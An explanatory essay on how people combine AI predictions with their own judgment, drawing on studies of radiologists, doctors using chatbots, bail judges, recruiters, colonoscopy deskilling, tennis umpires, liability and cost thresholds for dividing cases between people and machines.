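Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to one's own information, and automation neglect means giving it less. Agarwal and colleagues found neglect, but they proved that neglect alone cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who underweights a prediction, and makes no other mistake, adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If the prediction changes the radiologist's decision, someone who gave it the right weight would have made the same change. Automation bias can do harm because the person may adjust too far.

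The harm came from a different error, which the paper calls signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, so they in effect counted some of the evidence twice.

For example, suppose that before anyone looks at an X-ray, a disease is as likely to be present as absent, so the odds are 1 to 1. A radiologist and an AI system each examine the image and put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of disease. If they relied on unrelated evidence, multiplying their odds correctly gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If both responded to the same shadow, the second estimate adds nothing and the odds remain 4 to 1, or 80%. A surgeon who operates only when the probability exceeds 90% would operate in the first case and wait in the second. Most real cases fall between the two.

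Double-counting evidence can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and the AI system gives a particular patient a 30% probability of having it. That looks like evidence of disease, because it is nearly four times the odds for an average patient. A radiologist who had already estimated 50%, and who treated the prediction as independent, would go up to 79%. But if both estimates rest on the same shadow on the scan, the system's lower figure is a reason to lower the 50% estimate.

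The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source with this model:

final odds = (AI evidence)<sup>*b*</sup> × (own odds)<sup>*d*</sup>

Here "AI evidence" is the factor by which the prediction would change the odds. Both *b* and *d* would be 1 for someone who weighed independent evidence correctly. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.87 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI evidence far less weight than their own. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would rise from 50% to about 59% instead of 79%. Underweighting the AI evidence makes the mistake smaller, but the radiologist still moves in the wrong direction. This also happened in the data. When the system gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities on average, when they should have reported lower ones.

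Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by how double-counting would affect each one, and compared the radiologists' errors with and without the AI prediction. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.22 overall.

| Effect of double-counting on the estimate | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the prediction |
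| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves it the right way, and no further than it should go | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The gain in the first group was large, but the other two groups contain three quarters of the readings. Weighted by group size, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, so an accurate system appeared to make no difference.

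The same mistake can lead a person to reject a finding that rests on a hidden pattern. Suppose the odds of disease are even before a scan is examined. From the scan, a system puts them at 4 to 1, or 80%, and a radiologist who sees nothing wrong puts them at 1 to 2. Multiplying the two odds gives 2 to 1, or 67%. But the system analysed the same image, and if it had already taken into account everything that made the scan look normal to the radiologist, the correct probability is still 80%. A normal-looking scan is therefore a weaker reason to overrule such a system than it seems.

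### Why most cases were best left to one side

If people are bad at combining a prediction with their own judgement, it may be better not to show them the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for each case: the AI system alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the prediction. When the system was nearly certain that an abnormality was absent, its prediction improved the radiologists' readings, but the system alone did better still. When the system was uncertain, the radiologists did better without its prediction. The radiologist with the prediction was therefore the best option in few cases. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the prediction.

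The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the system also depends on the cost of mistakes. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the system should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100. If it cost far more, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the system's prediction.

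This conclusion depends on the mistakes people currently make. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would have them share many more cases with the system. Training might help them combine it better, but the experiment did not test any training. The calculation also considers one abnormality at a time, and it assumes that radiologists would not change how they read if they knew they were receiving only the cases that were difficult for the system.

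### The record before 2024

The radiology result fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

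When people outperformed the AI system, combining the two tended to improve on both. When the system outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the system's help 69%. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the system 73%, but together they reached 90%. A person who does little better than guessing has no good way to tell which outputs to reject, whereas someone who knows birds can often recognise the system's mistakes.

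MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the researchers work, reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work. That may be because a person can improve part of a draft and keep the rest, but can only accept or reverse a yes-or-no output.

These averages use a demanding comparison, since a combination can be worse than the AI system alone and still much better than the person alone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately*, found that eight radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans did better with an AI system than without it, but worse than the system alone, mainly because they did not follow it often enough. Biopsies, rather than a panel's opinion, had established the correct answer for every test case. A hospital that now relies on radiologists alone would gain by adding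 such a system, but might gain more by letting it decide.

In a second round, Chen and colleagues told the radiologists how accurate they and the system had been, and showed them the system's answer before they gave their own. The radiologists followed the system more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A majority vote among the assisted radiologists outperformed the system, evidently because their individual mistakes differed enough to cancel out. Few hospitals, however, could ask several radiologists to read every scan.

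### Doctors working with chatbots

Most of these experiments used systems that output a label or a probability. A chatbot can also give reasons and answer objections, which might help a doctor decide when to disagree. Two Stanford-led trials had more favourable results, although they used written cases instead of real patients.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in 2025, describes an experiment in which 92 doctors chose tests and treatments in five cases. A random half of them could use GPT-4, a chatbot model from OpenAI. They scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those with ordinary resources such as medical databases. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, but that figure comes from only 25 answers, so the difference between the chatbot and the doctors who used it could plausibly be several points in either direction.

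The second trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), was about diagnosis. It followed up an earlier experiment in which doctors using GPT-4 had done significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. The researchers suspected that the problem was how doctors used the chatbot, so they wrote instructions that made it analyse the case, compare its answer with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy doctors took part. In one group the chatbot answered first, and in the other the doctors answered first and could then revise.

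| Arrangement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before the chatbot | 82% |
| Doctors who answered after the chatbot | 85% |
| Chatbot alone | 87% |

The last three scores are too close to separate statistically. Everett and colleagues credit the new instructions for the improvement over the earlier experiment, because the cases and the chatbot's own scores were similar in both. That is plausible, but the doctors also differed. In the earlier experiment, 32% had never used a chatbot of this kind, compared with 8% in this one.

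The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions a patient would notice. On these, doctors who saw the chatbot's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first. Seeing a good answer early may have helped them think. They may also have stayed closer to the chatbot's answer, which raises scores when the chatbot is usually right but would lower them if it were usually wrong. Among doctors who answered first, consulting the chatbot improved these decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

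Asking the doctor first also made the chatbot's answer less independent. The doctors pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and it often repeated them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Its list included all three diagnoses a doctor had proposed for the same case in 48% of the sampled cases when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is counting their own opinion twice. Running the chatbot before giving it the doctor's answer would avoid this, and the doctor could still answer without seeing the result.

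Matching the chatbot's performance is better than lowering it, but it gives no evidence that the doctors' power to overrule the chatbot added anything. The trial's design made any benefit hard to show, because the doctors and the chatbot worked from the same written cases. In practice, a doctor can also examine the patient, notice that an answer sounds evasive, or remember an earlier visit. The trial could not measure the value of any of this, or how doctors' effort and skill might change after years of working with such a system. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies on clinicians and chatbots, likewise found that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, and it judged the evidence highly uncertain.

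### Judges who override a risk score

Judges deciding on bail choose whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They see the defendant in court, so they may have contextual information that doctors reading a written case do not. A risk score typically uses recorded facts such as age, charge and criminal history.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated what New York City would gain if an algorithm ranked defendants by risk in place of the judges. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem), so the researchers relied on differences in leniency among judges who handle similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the outcomes.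 In their simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly meant failing to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

These gains are predicted, and no court had put the policy into practice. A judge may also have aims the algorithm was not built to account for, such as protecting a particular witness or keeping a parent with their children. The researchers checked several other aims, including reducing violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could still do better, but they could not check every reason a judge might have.

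Judges usually receive an algorithm's score and may depart from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking recent events, though the evidence for these differences is only suggestive.

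An average would have hidden this minority. If a court abolished overrides because most of them fail, it would also lose its best decisions. It may be hard to identify in advance the judges who override well. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit from its help. A court could instead look at each judge's past overrides, but it would need many of them, and it could not learn how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

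### When an override adds value

When the answer is yes or no, overriding the system is correct only if the system is wrong. Suppose the system is right in 90% of similar cases, so the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 9. An override is then more likely right than wrong only if the person has information that is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. If the system is right 97% of the time, the information must be more than 32 times as likely. As systems improve, less of what a person might know will be strong enough to justify an override.

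Some contextual information easily meets this standard. If a system flags a shadow on a lung as probable cancer, but the doctor knows that a surgeon operated on that spot last month, the shadow is probably a scar. The system did not have this fact, and it bears directly on the diagnosis. A vague feeling that the scan looks fine meets neither condition, because it comes from the image the system has already analysed.

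Sometimes a person has reason to doubt an AI's output but no reason to believe the opposite. If a nurse attached the electrodes in the wrong places, an AI reading of the electrocardiogram may be worthless, but that does not mean the patient's heart is healthy. The sensible response is to repeat the recording. A person who can only accept or reverse the output cannot do this, so the power to order another test may be more useful than the power to overrule.

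A doctor can also accept the prediction but reject the recommended action, as with the frail patient for whom waiting was better than a biopsy. Studies that score every decision against the correct diagnosis would count waiting as a mistake if the nodule turned out to be cancer. Such studies measure how well people overrule predictions but provide little evidence of how well people weigh harms.

When the dispute is about the prediction, an override helps if the person has independent contextual information and can judge how much weight to give it. Judging the weight is harder than having the information. The radiologists in the Agarwal experiment knew that the system used only the X-ray, yet they still counted the same evidence twice. The formula that combined their estimates with the system's predictions avoided this error and beat both the system and most of the radiologists. A hospital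 could use such a formula to benefit from its radiologists' knowledge, but the formula would then make the decision, with the radiologists supplying information for it.

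## How does holding the final say change a person's effort, skill and liability?

The comparisons so far took a person's knowledge as fixed. But how much a radiologist learns from a scan depends on how closely they look, and they may look less closely if software will make the decision anyway. Over several years, they may lose some of their skill. Whoever officially decides can expect the blame when something goes wrong, so they have a reason to choose the option that is easiest to defend, even if another would be better for the patient.

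### Why a person may work less when the machine decides

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to a workplace with an AI system. In one example, a firm has a hiring manager and an AI that can both assess candidates for a job. The firm first announces which of them will decide. The manager then chooses how hard to study the candidates. Whichever party lacks the final say reports its findings in a form the other can verify, and the other then makes the choice.

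The manager and the firm want slightly different things:

| Choice | Value to the firm | Value to the manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager's favourite candidate | *αB* | *b* |
| The firm's favourite candidate | *B* | *βb* |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| An unsuitable candidate | a large loss | a large loss |

*α* and *β*, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how content each side is with the other's favourite. At first nobody knows which candidate is which, and a bad hire is bad enough that both sides would rather hire nobody than pick at random.

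The manager's effort, *e*, is the probability of learning what the candidates are worth. It has a cost *g*(*e*), which rises more and more steeply. The AI learns the same thing with probability *E*, without any effort, and then picks the firm's favourite. If the manager has the final say, the payoffs are:

firm: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

manager: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*)

In other words, a manager who knows the candidates hires their own favourite, and one who doesn't know them accepts the AI's suggestion if there is one. If the AI has the final say, the manager's knowledge counts only when the AI has failed:

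firm: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

manager: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

The manager keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. Writing *g*′(*e*) for the cost of that last bit of effort, this gives:

manager decides: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *Eβ*)*b*

AI decides: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*

Since *β* is at most 1, the manager never works harder when the AI has the final say than when the manager does. If the AI decides, much of the manager's work is wasted because the AI has already settled the matter. The work always counts when the manager decides, but a good AI still reduces the manager's effort, because the manager can skip the reading and accept a suggestion that is nearly as good. That temptation grows as the AI succeeds more often (a higher *E*) and as the manager likes its choices more (a higher *β*).

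### A worked example

Let *b* and *B* both be 1, let *α* be 0.9 and *β* be 0.5, and let effort cost *e*²/2, so *g*′(*e*) is *e*. Without an AI, the manager puts in full effort and always hires their own favourite, and the firm gets 0.90.

Suppose the firm now adds an AI that succeeds 60% of the time. If the manager decides, the manager's effort falls to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the firm gets 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.81. If the AI decides, the manager's effort falls to 0.40, and the firm gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.744. The firm does worse with the AI than without it in both cases, and it loses more when the AI decides.

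| How often the AI succeeds | Effort if the manager decides | Firm's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.810 | 0.70 | 0.741 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.40 | 0.744 |
| 87.5% | 0.56 | 0.889 | 0.13 | 0.889 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.924 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

AI authority overtakes the manager's at 87.5%, but it beats having no AI only above about 89%. (The working paper also offers a shortcut formula for cases like this one, but it has the ratio of the two efforts upside down and would wrongly give the decision to the AI at 60%.)

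The harm in this example depends on the manager working at full effort without the AI. If effort is twice as burdensome, the manager without an AI learns the candidates' worth only half the time, and the firm's payoff is 0.45. The 60% AI then raises that payoff to about 0.71 if the manager decides and 0.67 if the AI does. The AI still has to exceed 87.5% before the firm does better by letting it decide. So an imperfect AI does the most harm where people were already working hard, and can do a lot of good where they were not.

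The argument for leaving the manager in charge also holds only if the manager and the AI disagree to some extent. If the manager liked the AI's choices as much as their own (*β* = 1), they would work equally hard whether or not they had the final say, and the firm should let the AI decide.

Athey and colleagues conclude from this that a firm may do better with an AI that is less reliable than it could be, because the manager then stays alert. The firm may even want what they call an antagonistic AI, biased towards choices that the manager dislikes. In the example, if the manager valued the AI's choice at 0.1 instead of 0.5, effort with the 60% AI would rise from 0.70 to 0.94 and the firm's payoff from 0.81 to 0.88. But the bias also makes the AI's choices worse for the firm, so this works only if the bias hurts the manager much more than it hurts the firm.

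The model leaves out much that matters for hidden patterns. It assumes each party either learns the truth or knows that it hasn't, so nobody is confidently wrong. It also assumes each can verify what the other reports, but a radiologist can't verify a finding that no person can see. It covers a single decision, so it can't capture skill fading over time, and it includes no courts, colleagues or patients who might assign blame.

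### What recruiters did with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to be interviewed for a software job. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was. He randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters with an AI knew its accuracy and could reject its advice. The recruiters practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

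| Help | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 20 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |
| AI right over 99% of the time | 85% | 19 |

The experiment's best-known result, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, is much less certain than it sounds. The difference in how often they made the right choice, 75% versus 74%, could easily be chance. The gap is clearer on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but even there it is only just statistically significant.

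The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the better one, although they did not open significantly more of its contents. But the results for recruiters who had no AI do not fit the model. Under the model, they should have worked hardest because they had nothing to fall back on, yet they spent about as little time as the recruiters with the 85% AI. So the better AI did not noticeably reduce people's effort. The worse AI made them slower and perhaps more careful, possibly because people check advice more when it is often wrong.

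Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises the more basic objection that the figures suggest the recruiters intervened too much. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who supervised it were right only 74% of the time. Those with the nearly perfect AI fell to about 85% by rejecting good advice. A firm that gave recruiters a worse AI to keep them alert would therefore lose accuracy to preserve supervision that was making the results worse. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The recruiters' instructions differed only slightly, with one AI described as performing "very well" and the other "well", and nobody can tell which words, if any, changed their behaviour.

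More experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75% AI but worse with the better AIs, apparently because they were more willing to rely on their own judgment, which helps when the AI's advice is poor.

### Does skill fade with use?

If people look less closely for long enough, they may become worse at looking. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. These patterns are visible to people, so the doctor can check each mark by looking.

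Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to figures published by HMP Global Learning Network. The doctors were experienced, and Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

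A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop. Workload may have changed over the same period, and the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed from earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex does not remove. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the result as a signal, which can suggest a hypothesis but cannot establish one.

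A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
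| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was switched on. After it was switched off, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. Individually, six doctors found growths less often than before, and five found them more often.

The two studies may both be right. Budzyń's team looked at doctors who were still using AI on other patients, so those doctors may have grown used to waiting for the marks on the screen. The doctors in Pedersen's study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work alone again. They also cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking growths, which could explain how the habit forms.

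But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a growth. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and up to two years of added practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The doctors also judged the size of the growths themselves. Pedersen and colleagues point out that practice could also have hidden a loss in a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years.

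Even if the decline is real, a clinic might gain overall. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. That increase is larger than the drop in detection among Budzyń's doctors when they worked without AI. The drop matters when the software is unavailable or misses something, because the doctor is then the only safeguard.

When an AI detects a pattern that no person can see, such as signs of weak heart pumping in an electrocardiogram, clinicians have no unaided detection skill to lose. They could still lose the habit of checking whether the output makes sense for the patient, for instance whether the electrodes were in the right place. None of these studies measured that skill, although a useful override depends on it.

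### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

The recruiters and endoscopists all kept the final say, but professional tennis sometimes gives it to a machine. Since 2006, players at many top tournaments have been able to challenge a line call and have it decided by Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to work out where the ball landed. Its average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball.

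*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found that tennis umpires made 8% fewer mistakes on balls landing within 100 mm of the line once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. The researchers measured umpires' earlier accuracy using Hawk-Eye recordings from a trial period before players could challenge calls. Umpires could have relaxed after the change, since Hawk-Eye would correct the mistakes that players noticed, but Almog and colleagues think they paid closer attention because they disliked being corrected in public.

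But the improvement was uneven. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the mistake rate rose by 34%, from roughly one in four to one in three, as umpires started to call more close balls in. This was most notable on close serves, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024).

The rules of tennis explain why. A challenge can correct an umpire who wrongly lets a rally continue, but a rally stopped by a wrong "out" call cannot be resumed. The umpire then has to replay the point or award it to the challenger, often in front of an angry player and crowd. Almog and colleagues estimated from the pattern of calls that umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out than they had before.

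The threat of correction made umpires more accurate overall, but also pushed them towards whichever mistake was less embarrassing. It is unclear how far this applies to medicine. Umpires learn within seconds that they were wrong, and thousands of people see it. A radiologist overruled by software may never find out, which would remove much of the reason to try harder. The bias towards the mistake that harms the decision-maker less seems more likely to carry over, because the risk of lawsuits already pushes doctors that way.

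### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. After years of relying on automation, they had little practice at this, and they made serious errors and stalled the plane. Public attention settled more readily on what the pilots did in the last few minutes than on how airlines and manufacturers had arranged the work.

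A doctor who signs off on patterns they cannot perceive similarly has formal authority from the hospital, but real authority lies mostly with the software. Because the doctor signed, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. The bank employees whom Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed were already explaining loan refusals they had not made themselves.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make this worse. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials be free to depart from its output, and some require that their involvement be meaningful. Green objects that all of them are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people are poor at judging which outputs to reject, and that telling them to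 use their discretion doesn't make them better at it.

He argues that the rule itself then does harm. An agency can introduce a doubtful algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each case. If the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. The rule may therefore leave the public less protected, because without the official the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

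The bail research supports Green's view for most judges, but about one in ten improved on the algorithm. Unassisted radiologists also did better than AI when the AI was uncertain. Green's objection is strongest against rules that require a person to be present but don't require evidence that the person helps.

### How liability can push a doctor either way

The usual question in a malpractice case is whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would have. If AI software correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist dismissed the flag, the patient's lawyer can also show the jury the stored warning.

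In an online experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), American adults imagined that they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had used no AI, had used an AI that also missed the abnormality, or had disagreed with an AI that found it. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had also missed it, they were not clearly less likely to side with the patient than when the radiologist had used no AI. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist.

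Reading a short description at home differs from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. But lawyers and insurers settle many claims by guessing what a jury would do, so even a rough idea of jurors' instincts can affect how doctors behave.

The experiment suggests that doctors take more risk when they wrongly disagree with the AI than when they wrongly agree with it, which is about as bad for them as being wrong without an AI. A doctor can respond by following every flag. In the earlier biopsy example, leaving a cancer alone was nine times as harmful as a needless biopsy, so the threshold for a biopsy was 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose that ignoring a correct flag also exposes the doctor to a lawsuit that feels ten times as bad as a needless biopsy. The threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%, and patients with a 6% risk of cancer get a lung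 biopsy mainly to protect the doctor.

Liability can also make a doctor less willing to act on a flag. If the software recommends something that other doctors would not do, a doctor who follows it and harms the patient cannot easily claim to have followed accepted practice. Adding a legal risk of 2 to the harm of a needless biopsy raises the threshold for ordering one to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, so the doctor will ignore some flags that the patient would have wanted checked. (All these numbers are invented.) Whether liability does more to encourage or discourage acting on a flag probably depends on the next step, because a painless ultrasound is easy to defend, but surgery on an organ that looks normal to every radiologist is not.

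Patterns that people cannot see change the legal question. When a radiologist misses a visible tumour, another radiologist can look at the scan and judge whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If nobody could have seen it, the radiologist did nothing wrong by missing it, and the only remaining question is whether they should have trusted the software. In the EAGLE trial, half of the patients whom the software flagged had no heart scan within 90 days. Many of the decisions not to scan may have been sensible, but each left a record that could look bad later. A clinic worried about this might prefer not to run the software, which would protect its doctors but leave some patients' weak hearts undetected.

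### What might help, and what has been tried

Paying people to be accurate is an obvious remedy for low effort, but it cannot do much for someone who is already trying and weighs the evidence badly. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job. Dell'Acqua also suggests stronger incentives and more engaging work, but his experiment did not compare them. When Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a bonus for accuracy, it made no significant difference.

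The evidence so far on training doctors to understand AI is discouraging. Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled when the model gave wrong advice. A doctor who knows that a system can be wrong may still not recognise when it is wrong about a particular patient.

To protect skills, a clinic could have its doctors do some examinations without AI. The Norwegian trial gives this some indirect support, since doctors who went back to working alone did about as well as they had at the start. However, the trial did not test regular practice without AI, and less experienced doctors working alone would miss some growths that AI would have helped them find. The clinic would have to weigh those missed growths against the value of having doctors who can manage when the software fails.

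Tennis offers the best field evidence that machine review can make people more careful, but it also shows that they focus on avoiding the mistakes that hurt them most. A hospital that adopted machine review would need to track missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy could improve while one type of error became more common.

Bernstein and colleagues tested a modest remedy for blame by telling jurors the AI's error rates. This can help a radiologist who ignored a system with many false alarms, but it would offer little protection to one who ignored a very accurate system. Elish's argument suggests a larger change, in which the hospital or manufacturer would carry more of the liability for decisions it effectively controls. Doctors would then have less reason to follow or ignore the software out of fear of blame. They might also have less reason to check its output,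 but no experiment described here measured either effect.

Green proposes putting the burden on the institution before anything goes wrong. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would have to justify using it, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The proposal is untested, but the agency could practically collect the evidence by comparing decisions made with and without the human overseer. On Dell'Acqua's figures, a firm that asked recruiters to oversee the 85% AI would fail that test by about 11 percentage points.

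## By what rule should cases be divided between people and machines?

A person may improve a machine's decisions a great deal on some cases and not at all on others, so an institution can divide the cases instead of using one arrangement for all. The simplest rule compares the cost of having a person read a case with the harm that reading is expected to prevent.

### The expected cost of a human reading

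Suppose an AI system reads a screening scan and gives a probability *p* that the patient has a disease. The hospital can close the case on that basis or pay a radiologist to read the scan. Let *d* be the share of diseased patients whom radiologists detect, *M* the cost of a missed disease, *r* the cost of a reading, *f* the share of healthy people whom radiologists wrongly recall for more tests, and *k* the cost of each such recall. The system should close the case alone when

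*p* × *d* × *M* < *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *k*

The left side is the average harm a reading would prevent, and the right side is the cost of the reading plus the expected cost of false alarms.

In an invented example, a miss costs 100,000, radiologists detect 75% of diseased patients, a reading costs 10, and radiologists recall 3% of healthy people at 500 each. Reading a healthy person's scan then costs 25 on average, and reading a diseased person's scan saves about 75,000, so the expected costs and savings balance when the probability of disease, *p*, is about 1 in 3,000. If one in 200 people screened has the disease, the average risk is fifteen times that threshold. The system can therefore close a case only if it can identify the patient's risk as far below average.

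The same values also produce an upper threshold, at a *p* of about 1.9%. Radiologists miss the disease in a quarter of patients who have it, so a reading may wrongly reassure someone at high risk. Above the threshold, it is better to send the patient straight for more tests, and radiologists would read only the scans between the two thresholds.

If radiologists cannot see a pattern at all, *d* is zero, and no probability of disease is high enough to justify paying for a reading. The useful choice is then usually between closing the case and ordering a confirming test, if one is available. A test that costs 200, detects 90% of diseased patients and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones is worth ordering when the probability of disease is above about 1 in 400.

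### When the probabilities or costs are wrong

The threshold of 1 in 3,000 moves a long way when one of the values behind it changes:

| Change to the example | System closes cases below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 3,000 |
| A miss costs 20,000 | 1 in 600 |
| A miss costs 1,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Radiologists detect only 25% of the disease | 1 in 1,000 |
| The system's probabilities are three times too low | 1 in 9,000 on the system's own scale |

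The last row describes a miscalibrated system. A system is calibrated if, among the patients it rates at a 1 in 3,000 risk, about one in 3,000 has the disease. A high AUC does not guarantee this, because a system could rank patients perfectly and still estimate every risk at a third of its true value. If the hospital left the threshold at 1 in 3,000, patients at that threshold would have an actual risk of 1 in 1,000, and closing each case would save 25 and lose 75 on average.

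Such small risks are hard to check. A hospital would have to follow up about 9,000 closed cases, and find no disease in any of them, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 3,000. *TRUST* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to breast screening. It looks for the largest share of mammograms that can go unread while a statistical upper limit on the cancer rate among them stays low enough.

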